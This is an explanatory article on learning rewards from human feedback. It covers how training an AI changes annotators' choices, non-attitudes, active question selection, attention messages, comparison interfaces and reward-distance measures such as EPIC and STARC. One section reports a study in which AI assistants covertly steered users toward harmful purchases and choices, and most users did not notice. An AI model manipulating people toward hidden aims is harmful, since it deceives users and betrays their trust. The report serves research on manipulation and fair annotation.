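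Upholding the principle cost participants little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. They also had to guess how the AI would learn from them. Depending on the algorithm, the same rejection could teach an AI to make fairer offers or to predict that offers of a certain size would be rejected.

Rejections are hard to use for reward inference because a rejection can mean "I would rather have nothing than this split" or "don't make offers like this". An algorithm that assumes the first meaning will overestimate how much people dislike an unfair split. Sophie's human teachers caused a similar misunderstanding when they rewarded an empty bowl to show the robot what to pick up.

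Later experiments made some other explanations less likely. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The webcam icon might have made people feel watched, but the researchers said in GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* that the effect remained without the icon. Participants who came back two or three days after the first session, which took about five minutes, played as they had before, even though they now knew they were no longer training an AI.

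This could mean that training the AI made people care more about fairness, but it could equally reflect habit or a wish to be consistent. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, Kool cautioned that the team had not examined people's motives and that some may just have been doing what was easiest.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. Some would later make offers to this AI, so their most profitable plan was to accept low offers during training and teach it to do the same. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. However, someone who thinks carefully and wants AI to promote fairness would also reject those offers.

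Whether the change is an error depends on what the designer wants to learn. Treiman told the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that people might drive especially carefully if they knew they were training a self-driving car. Their driving would be the wrong data for predicting traffic in a city where people often run short yellow lights, but a designer who wants to know how cars ought to drive might prefer it. Chatbot annotators generally know that they are training an AI, so a designer cannot tell from their answers alone how they would have judged the same replies as ordinary users.

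### Whether there is a settled preference to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that people have a preference and considered what else affects their answers. Survey researchers have long worried that some answers have no preference behind them. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly correlated. On some issues, the answers looked almost random. Converse called such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change greatly when "I don't know" is an option.

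Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to chatbot training and distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct while answering. A constructed preference depends on real considerations, but only the ones that come to mind. For example, people may choose option A over option B but rate B higher. They may also judge a treatment differently depending on whether they read that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die.

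Some disagreements arise because annotators interpret the question differently. When asked to pick the more "helpful" reply, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each could give the same answer every time, so checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves would not detect this difference.

Discarding people whose answers vary can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their harmfulness data, average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in one direction. Some of them may also have had real but weak preferences. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, an algorithm can reasonably learn that they lean towards A, provided that the other 25% reflects changing considerations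 and not just the order of the replies on the screen.

A preference can be unstable even when the choice is concrete. For example, describing the same odds differently can change which of two medical treatments a person chooses. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept that comparing two clips or two pieces of text is much easier than giving an opinion on foreign policy. The hardest comparisons involve a trade-off the person has never had to settle, such as how many minutes of delay a slightly safer drive is worth.

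The results of the driving study have two possible explanations. People may have had a stable view about speed and safety, and the videos may have changed how skilful they thought the car was. Or they may have formed their view while watching, influenced by the crash or successful overtaking they had just seen. If the videos changed only their beliefs about the car's skill, they should affect only comparisons in which that skill matters. If people formed their view while watching, a crash video should also make them more cautious about unrelated risks, such as which ladder to buy. Adding a few questions about unrelated risks would help to distinguish a change in beliefs from a preference formed on the spot.

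### Separating a change in expression from a change in values

An intervention can change the rule people use to answer, what they believe, or what they value. A lesson in partial return or regret is meant to change only the rule. All three changes can produce the same choices, so the experimenter needs other measurements to tell them apart. The table shows the results expected if only one of the three had changed.

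| Measurement | Answering rule changed | Beliefs changed | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of outcomes (a coin, a delay, a crash) before and after | Same | Same | Different |
| Choices on another day, without the instruction | Return to normal | Stay different until corrected | Stay different |
| Untouched questions about the same values | Same | Same, unless they depend on the same belief | Different |

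Participants should rate outcomes rather than whole clips, because a clip's rating could change for any of the three reasons. A control group should also rate the outcomes twice, because people's ratings can drift without any intervention. At the retest, participants need to know that they can answer in their own way.

No single measurement is decisive. The people who kept rejecting unfair offers after two or three days seem to belong in the last column, but they played the same game again and may have repeated a habit. A different task, such as dividing money with a stranger who cannot refuse, would better test whether they had come to value fairness more.

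In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (2025), participants responded to offers in the ultimatum game before and after learning about someone else's preferences. Both times, they believed that every offer came from a different, randomly chosen person, so their responses could not be a reaction to one familiar partner. The result, as the title states, is that inequality aversion can be taught. People who learn how another person judges may start to judge that way themselves, which is a risk when teaching annotators a rule that is not their own.

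The lessons in the delivery game offer only indirect evidence on this point. The partial-return group's lukewarm survey answers suggest that the lesson had not convinced people, but a survey at the end cannot show whether it had partly changed their views. The researchers did not measure how much people cared about the future of the delivery before and after the lessons.

#### An experiment that tried to change people's minds

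Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three AI assistants. One was neutral and tried to help. The other two secretly aimed to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

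Before the conversations, the groups' ratings of the best option and of the assistant's secret favourite did not differ significantly. Afterwards, people who had talked to a manipulative assistant rated the favourite higher and the best option lower than the neutral group did, by between 0.34 and 0.84 standard deviations. In the emotional problems, people who talked to the simpler manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in 42% of their decisions, compared with 13% in the neutral group. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

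For purchases, the paper's abstract reports that 62.3% of people moved to a harmful option after talking to the simpler manipulative assistant, and 35.8% after talking to the neutral one. Its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. Many people moved to a harmful option even when the assistant was trying to help, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the two groups, 26.5 or 33.1 percentage points.

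This is good evidence that the conversations changed people's ratings, but it does not show that they changed people's values. One harmful purchase was a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, and an assistant could make it attractive by persuading buyers that the seller was reliable. Those buyers would still want a working product at a low price. The researchers could have asked people how much they cared about price and reliability before and after the conversation. They could also have asked people to rate the products again after the debriefing, since buyers whose values had not changed should no longer want the fake product once they learned the facts. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the study did not follow people over time, so it is also unclear how long the changes would last.

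### When influencing annotators is legitimate

The manipulative assistants hid their aim, and most people did not notice. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative assistant found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Annotators' satisfaction with a training course is therefore weak evidence that the course was fair to them. A course must at least be open about its aim, but even open influence may defeat the purpose of asking people for their preferences.

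Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that annotators may serve. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or whether a community finds it offensive. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

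If the annotators' role is to apply the designers' judgement, the designers can teach them a rule, test them against model answers and overrule their mistakes. A delivery company that knows how it wants its vehicles to drive can reasonably teach annotators to compare partial returns, even if they find the rule odd. The algorithm must then interpret their answers by the same rule. If it assumes they compared regret instead, it will wrongly infer that they don't care where the vehicle ends up.

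Teaching people to read a display correctly, or giving them accurate facts about an agent's brakes, can improve the evidence they provide. But telling them which answer the designers expect makes that evidence useless, because evidence is useful only if it could have come out differently. The videos in the driving study show how similar informing people and biasing them can be. They gave opposite impressions of the same car, so at least one group was probably misled about its ability. This is acceptable in an experiment about beliefs, but an annotation project should show people a representative sample of the agent's driving.

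If annotators have authority, designers can brief them but should not steer them towards a conclusion. Designers should also tell annotators how their answers will affect the system. Coyne gives the example of asking whether a system should be able to produce a certain output, instead of only whether the output is offensive. The ultimatum experiments suggest that knowing this will change some answers. Such changes are not bias here, because the annotators' task is to decide how the system should behave.

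Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers accept their decisions. A quiz that removes a third or more of the participants, as in the delivery experiments, could leave a group that represents only people who are good at quizzes. Agreement among annotators is also a poor check, since a representative group may disagree for good reasons.

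A single project can involve all three purposes, and Coyne recommends splitting it into parts and treating each according to its purpose. A company with delivery robots could train annotators to apply its own rule about battery use and ask safety engineers how likely a collision is. A representative group of residents could then decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable, after learning how quickly the robots can stop.

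## Choosing the comparisons and directing attention during a session

In the delivery-game experiments, researchers chose every pair of clips before participants answered. A learning system can instead pick each pair during the session, using the answers it already has. It can also show the person a message about which part of the behaviour to look at.

### Picking the most informative question

Researchers who study robots often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The algorithm then has to infer only the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a loop for doing this:

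1. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights.
2. It picks the pair of behaviours whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most.
3. The person chooses one of the two. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of that choice under those weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It uses the updated distribution to pick the next pair.

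The expected reduction in uncertainty is the *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average over the weights w of H(answer given w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the person chooses option A with probability p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, because people sometimes choose the worse option. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the algorithm can't predict.

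Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, that the person wants a fast robot or a slow one:

| Options | Chance of A if they want fast | Chance of A if they want slow | H(answer) | Average H given the weights | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different speeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 bits |
| Slightly different speeds | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.007 bits |
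| Identical movements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

If the person chooses A, the probability that they want a fast robot rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the first question, but only to 0.55 with the second.

An older method, *volume removal*, in effect looks only at how evenly the predicted answers split, so it gives the first and last rows of the table the same top score, although nobody can learn anything from a choice between identical movements. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a question that splits the range in half but that hardly anyone could answer. In their simulations and a study with a real robot, information gain led to faster learning, and users found its questions easier.

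The algorithm optimizes only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. It can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the person's time, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 bits, it would ask the first question in the table but not the second.

Whether a question counts as easy depends on the preference model. If one delivery vehicle drives three plain cells towards its destination and the other drives three away, an algorithm that assumes partial return predicts that either answer is equally likely, whatever a plain cell is worth. It therefore calculates that the question has no information gain and would not favour it. A person who looks ahead would find the question easy, and a series of such answers would show that the model was wrong. Choosing questions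 by information gain can therefore prevent the algorithm from collecting the answers that would reveal a mismatched model.

The logistic curve depends only on the gap in reward, but Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also answer with little confidence when two options are entirely dissimilar. Their model allows for this, and their algorithm constructs new options instead of searching a fixed collection. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, collects a confidence rating with each choice. Its algorithm assumes a fixed level of noise when picking a question, because the rating doesn't exist yet.

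Calculating information gain requires a sample of plausible reward functions, which is hard to draw when the reward function is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to draw one. For chatbots, some methods choose which annotator to ask as well as which replies to show. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, cautions that researchers have not fully studied how well the approximations behind such methods work for deep networks.

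### Finding what earlier teaching neglected

The loop needs a starting distribution. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) derives it from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. Good demonstrations reduce the number of questions needed, but if they were misleading, the algorithm must use its first questions to correct the distribution.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup. The person may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. The usual model of demonstrations scores a path by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the results. Merker and colleagues also multiply each term by the person's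 level of attention to that feature. When that level is zero, every possible weight for the feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

The researchers look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. People who care about a distance and attend to it tend to keep it steady, so high variance suggests neglect or indifference. The threshold for high variance depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate robots that pursue the feature and robots that ignore it, then check which group the demonstrations resemble more. A language model estimates which features people are likely to care about, because asking about every fork on the table would waste the person's time.

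Variance would be of little use for a feature that hardly changes. If the laptop sits in a corner that every sensible path avoids, the distance to it will stay steady whether or not anyone is thinking about it. The two simulated groups would then have similar variance, and the diagnosis would depend mostly on the language model's guess.

In their first study, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the neglected feature and ask for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, they replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, so that people who had struggled to demonstrate something would not have to try again. The method uses the diagnosis both to repair the starting distribution and to direct the person's attention.

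#### Repairing the starting distribution

The algorithm summarises what it inferred from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. It then edits this separately for each group of features:

| Group | Centre of the distribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As inferred from the demonstrations | As inferred from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Zero | None, so all allowed weights are equally plausible |
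| Irrelevant | Zero | Higher if the language model is surer that the feature is irrelevant |

For the last group, the researchers asked the language model about each feature ten times. If it called the fork irrelevant in eight of the ten answers, the confidence was 80% of the typical confidence for a well-taught feature.

Most of the algorithm's uncertainty is now about the weights of the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are usually those in which the two paths differ on these features. The algorithm therefore needs no special rule for asking about them.

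#### Directing attention

Before the comparisons, the person reads a message such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", with a request to focus on that feature. The algorithm then interprets the answers with a modified logistic formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))))

Here φₗ is the value of feature l along a path, wₗ is its weight, and βₗ is the attention the person gives it. Without a message, every feature has the same positive β. With the message, β stays the same for the named feature and drops to zero for the others.

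For example, suppose path A is one point better for distance to the human and path B is two points better for distance to the laptop. A person who considers both distances would choose A with probability 0.27. If the message tells them to focus on the human and they do, the probability is 0.73. An algorithm that ignored the message could wrongly infer that the laptop hardly matters.

The message therefore gives people a new target preference model, much like the lessons in partial return. People must follow the message and ignore some things they care about for the inference to work.

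### Does directed attention help?

The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two of four relevant features. The researchers ranked a set of test paths by the inferred reward and scored the top 20 by their true reward. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the top paths scored 13.0% higher with the repaired starting distribution than with the standard one after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the stove settings.

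Correcting only the irrelevant features produced a smaller gain, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features. However, when the diagnosis wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, the algorithm discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

In the user study with the coffee-carrying robot, each of the 12 participants worked under all four combinations of starting distribution (standard or repaired) and message (present or absent). The neglected feature was the laptop in one task and the human in the other.

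Both changes improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each one alone beat the standard method, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.976). Together, they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (interaction p = 0.002). This makes sense because the repaired distribution leads to questions about the neglected feature, and the message helps people answer them.

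The message also reduced perceived workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated it 17.6 and 17.2 on average in the conditions with the message, and 24.7 and 25.1 in those without it. The starting distribution had no effect on workload. With the message, participants also found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, but they did not rate the questions' coverage of the task significantly higher. Their final ranking of the four conditions showed no significant preference.

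These are large effects for such a small study, but they apply to a narrow situation. A simulated teacher, not the participants, produced a single set of demonstrations for each task, and everyone started from the same misleading result. The repair's consistent benefit across 12 people doesn't show that it would work as well for other sets of demonstrations. The researchers also supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the diagnosis.

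The effect of the message also has two possible sources. The message may have changed how people chose, but the algorithm also switched to a different formula for interpreting their choices. A condition that showed the message and kept the ordinary formula would help separate the two. Reporting how closely the choices fit the attention formula would also help.

#### Losing the balance

In simulations with one neglected feature, the message helped at first, but the inferred reward got worse as the questions continued. The algorithm limits the sum of the squared weights to at most 1. Suppose the demonstrations correctly gave the laptop a weight of 0.8 and left the human at zero. The person then answers questions about the human alone and always prefers the path farther from them. If these answers push the human's weight up to 0.9, the laptop's can be at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The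 robot may now pass too close to the laptop to give the human a little more room. The answers can't correct this because the person never weighed one distance against the other.

Some participants noticed this limitation. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. The user study stopped after ten questions per task, so it may have tested the message only while it was still helpful. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the algorithm becomes more certain, but they have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

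#### Showing people what the learner expects

A robot can also show its current guess and let the person decide what to teach next, instead of naming a feature. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. In the feedback condition, the learner first moved towards the bin it predicted, and then the person's example showed the right one.

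Feedback helped when the learner began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. People saw its mistakes and gave more examples from the outer ring. Feedback made no difference to learning when the learner started without a bias. When the learner had no way to represent shape, feedback made its performance worse, because people kept trying to teach a rule it could not learn. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may have contributed to the gains, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect differed so much between learners.

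Messages about neglected features have the same limit. If the feature list omits something that matters, such as how noisily the robot moves, directing attention to the listed features cannot correct the inferred reward.

Huang and colleagues had a real robot use its gaze to show its guess. Only 9 of 17 participants understood this, and feedback improved learning only for them. Some of the others thought the robot was nodding.

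### Changing the scene to ask a better question

Sometimes no pair of paths in the current scene would be informative. If the shortest route to a customer is also the only one without asphalt, people who want speed and people who dislike asphalt will choose the same route. CRED, which Tung and colleagues tested with robot paths drawn as arrows, therefore changes the scene as well as the paths.

The algorithm draws several very different sets of weights from its current distribution. For each set, it plans the path that would be best if those weights were correct, a step the researchers call *counterfactual reasoning*. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these paths. An outer loop, called *environment design*, repeats the process in imagined scenes with different road surfaces or objects in other places. The algorithm then shows the person the most informative pair across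 all the scenes.

Each of the 25 participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The first comparison method picked from random paths in randomly altered scenes. The second kept the scene fixed and showed variations on the best path under the algorithm's average estimate of the weights. The table gives the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards.

| Task | CRED | Random paths and scenes | Variations on the current best path |
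|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random paths in the tabletop task. This is surprising given the gap between 0.97 and 0.75, but the task's outliers may explain it. The test ranks each person's difference between methods by size, so four people with very large differences in the opposite direction would be enough to prevent a significant result.

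The comparison with random paths also shows the limits of simulated answers. In simulated delivery tasks, random paths and scenes were competitive with CRED. But random paths did not have to reach the destination, and real people found them harder to interpret. Participants rated the ease of choosing at a median of 6 out of 7 for CRED and 4.5 for random paths. The logistic formula used to simulate answers has no term for how hard a path is to understand, so the simulations did not account for this difficulty.

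### Other ways to enter a judgement

A comparison of two clips gives the algorithm at most one bit of information. Asking people to judge several clips at once can produce more data, though not as much as the number of recorded preferences suggests. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, compares six interfaces and argues that researchers too often treat them as an implementation detail. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, but these are closely related because they all come from one judgement, so the developers processed them together to reduce overfitting.

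*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets people compare groups of clips. A circular chart sorts the clips by similarity. The user picks two groups from it, moves any clip that doesn't fit, and says which group is better. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the system records five preferences between individual clips. Recording every possible pair (15 in this example) had often led to poor policies in the researchers' trials.

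Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both interfaces to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each, in balanced order:

| Measure | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robot | 1043 | 648 |
| Recorded preferences that contradicted the true reward | 10.8% | 12.8% |

The group interface also produced 86.7% more recorded preferences. The difference in reward is large, but Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Seven of the ten people trained a better robot with the group interface, which could easily happen by chance. Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and the one who trained the best robot with it called it more cognitively demanding.

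Simulations suggest that the freedom to explore matters more than the groups themselves. For the same number of recorded preferences, groups suggested by the algorithm led to significantly worse policies than pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated user did better than pairs, though not significantly (p = 0.078). But this simulated user picked clips by their true rewards, which gave it a perfect overview of good and bad behaviour, while real users have to navigate an abstract chart.

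*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces in a study written up in 2022. Each of the 360 participants used one interface to improve either text summaries or the colours of photographs. Depending on the interface, they rated one option at a time, chose between two, rated several, or ranked several. The three ranking interfaces differed in whether they had no ties, ties, or both ties and gaps to show how much better one option was than another.

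Judging several options took longer per screen than choosing between two, but not significantly longer per option. People who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than the others. People who had to rank without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who could mark ties, perhaps because they had no other way to say that two options were equally good.

Ou and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between two options when speed matters, and using ranking with gaps when the number of questions is limited. They report that ranking with gaps led to the highest estimated satisfaction in both tasks, but their detailed results support this only for photographs. For summaries, ranking with gaps did not differ significantly from the other two kinds of ranking and scored lower than choosing between two options.

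Even these comparisons are uncertain. The interfaces used different optimisation algorithms, and for choices and rankings, the score was the algorithm's own estimate of how much the person liked the result. Participants could also stop once they were satisfied. They were not taught a reward that could be used to check which interface had captured preferences most accurately.

### When everyone answers different questions

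In an adaptive session, each answer affects the next question, so two people soon see different pairs. Suppose they both choose by the same logistic rule. One sees pairs whose options differ by 2 points and chooses the better option 88% of the time, while the other sees pairs that differ by 0.5 points and does so 62% of the time. Judging by accuracy, the first person would seem to conform much better, although both choose in the same way.

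Changes during a session are ambiguous for the same reason. Bıyık and colleagues found that selecting questions by information gain gives people especially easy ones at the start, so if people agree with the model less often later, they may be tired or the questions may be harder.

Adaptive selection doesn't by itself distort the inferred reward, because the update in the third step of the loop remains valid under a correct preference model as long as the algorithm picks questions using only the answers it has recorded. This reasoning doesn't cover comparisons that people choose themselves, as participants did about a third of the time with the group interface. Someone who keeps picking clips of high jumps is probably interested in jumping, but the algorithm learns only from which group they prefer.

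Researchers can still compare the final inferred rewards fairly if they assign the methods at random, or balance their order, and score every result on the same test cases. *Asking Smarter Questions* and the CRED study both used common test cases. But this comparison measures the combined effect of the answers and the questions. A message about the laptop might help because people judge each pair better, or because a few good early answers lead to better questions later.

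To separate these effects, researchers could save the list of questions that one participant received with the message and give it to another participant without the message. Across many such pairs of participants, differences in the answers would reflect the message and not the questions. Researchers could also add the same comparisons to every session and withhold the answers from the learning algorithm. Some of these comparisons should be ones on which partial return and regret disagree, because an algorithm that assumes one of the two models may rarely ask about them.

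## Measuring how close an inferred reward is to the true one

When participants have learned a known reward function, a researcher can compare it directly with the one the algorithm inferred. But comparing only the numbers can be very misleading. Suppose each ordinary step actually loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 50 and a crash loses 50. The algorithm gets the goal and crash right but infers that each step earns 1 point. That is an error of only 2 points per step, but the inferred function rewards extra steps instead of penalizing them.

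*Cosine similarity* is a common score for such a comparison. It multiplies the matching weights, adds up the products and divides by the length of each list, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Proportional lists score 1. The faulty weights score 4999/5001, or 0.9996.

| Reward function | Step | Goal | Crash | Cosine similarity to the truth | Straight-line distance from the truth | Best behaviour |
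|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 50 | −50 | 1 | 0 | Go straight to the goal |
| Doubled | −2 | 100 | −100 | 1 | 70.7 | Go straight to the goal |
| Faulty | 1 | 50 | −50 | 0.9996 | 2 | Never finish |

The faulty reward scores so well because the 1 point for a step is small compared with the 50 points for reaching the goal. But a vehicle can earn the 50 points only once, and it can earn the 1 point many times. Under the faulty reward, driving in circles for 100 steps earns 100 points, while driving straight to a goal five steps away earns 54.

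Straight-line distance has a different flaw. Doubling every weight doesn't change which drive is best, but the doubled weights are much farther from the true ones than the faulty reward's weights are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that if all of a reward function's values are shrunk almost to zero, there is almost no distance between it and its exact opposite, although the two rank all behaviour in reverse order.

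### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless. So is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the delivery game. Suppose a cell's potential is minus the number of moves left to the destination. Each move closer then earns an extra point and each move away loses one. A vehicle gains nothing by turning away and coming back, because the two changes cancel. Every drive that starts five moves away and arrives gains 5 points, so the best drive stays the best. If drives can also end at a sheep, that ending needs the same potential as the destination, or the two kinds of drive will gain different amounts.

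Shaping makes the individual rewards look very different. An ordinary move that had a reward of −1 now has a reward of 0 if it goes towards the destination and −2 if it goes away. A useful measure should be unaffected by this change but still distinguish the faulty reward in the table from the true one.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step preserves the ranking of policies only in some tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) mostly covers tasks that never end and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. In these tasks, a constant c adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. Drives in the delivery game vary in length, so a constant can change the ranking. Adding 2 to all three true weights gives 1, 52 and −48, which again makes it best never to finish.

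### Correlation

Pearson correlation works like cosine similarity but first subtracts the average from each list. It therefore ignores a constant added to every weight, so the weights 1, 52 and −48 have a correlation of 1 with the truth. Comparing weights also requires both reward functions to use the same features. Correlating the rewards for a sample of individual moves avoids this requirement, but shaping then lowers the score even though it doesn't change behaviour.

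Correlating the returns of complete drives is safer. Here are four drives from a cell five moves from the goal:

| Drive | True return | Return under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight to the goal | 46 | 54 |
| B: to the goal in 11 moves | 40 | 60 |
| C: crash on the third move | −52 | −48 |
| D: 100 moves without arriving | −100 | 100 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.01, so comparing returns reveals an error that was not visible in the weights. But this works only if the sample includes drives of very different lengths. Varying starting points also make the correlation unreliable. Gleave and colleagues show that adding large potentials to the starting states can push it towards 1 or −1 without changing the best behaviour under either reward.

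### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, to ignore both scaling and shaping. It takes the two reward functions and a sample of moves, and has two stages. The first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, every move out of s earns less. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels this change. The term for leaving s′ likewise cancels the effect of the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

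The second stage calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the sample of moves, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

A theorem limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward:

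lost return ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards. K is at least 1 and is larger when the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The limit holds even in environments the researcher has not tested, but it is loose. For example, if every true reward is either 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2 / (1 − γ), and the limit already exceeds this at a distance of 1/8.

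In practice, EPIC predicted performance better than the theorem promises. Gleave and colleagues learned several reward functions from simulated data for a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. They then trained new agents on each one, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

| Reward function | EPIC distance (random moves) | EPIC distance (random and expert moves) | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
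|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Inferred from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed Mirage, a reward function, to mislead the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so the first sample, drawn from random moves, made Mirage look better than the reward inferred from comparisons. Adding expert moves to the sample took the agent past the wall often enough to reveal the problem.

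EPIC's treatment of constants makes it risky for the delivery game. If the calculation ignores that a vehicle earns nothing after its drive ends, the weights 1, 52 and −48 are at distance zero from the true weights. To avoid this, the researcher has to add a final state in which every reward is zero.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's limit depends on the size of the rewards instead of on the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They propose a family of measures, *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), that takes the environment into account.

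STARC also ignores changes that redistribute reward between chance outcomes without altering the average. For example, if a tunnel leads to either of two exits with equal probability, giving 10 points at one exit and deducting 10 at the other yields the same average as giving none at either. Skalse and colleagues rely on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution.

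The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution. One option is the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. This measures how much better an action is than what that policy would do on average.
2. Divide each standard form by its overall size, which removes scaling.
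3. Measure the distance between the results.

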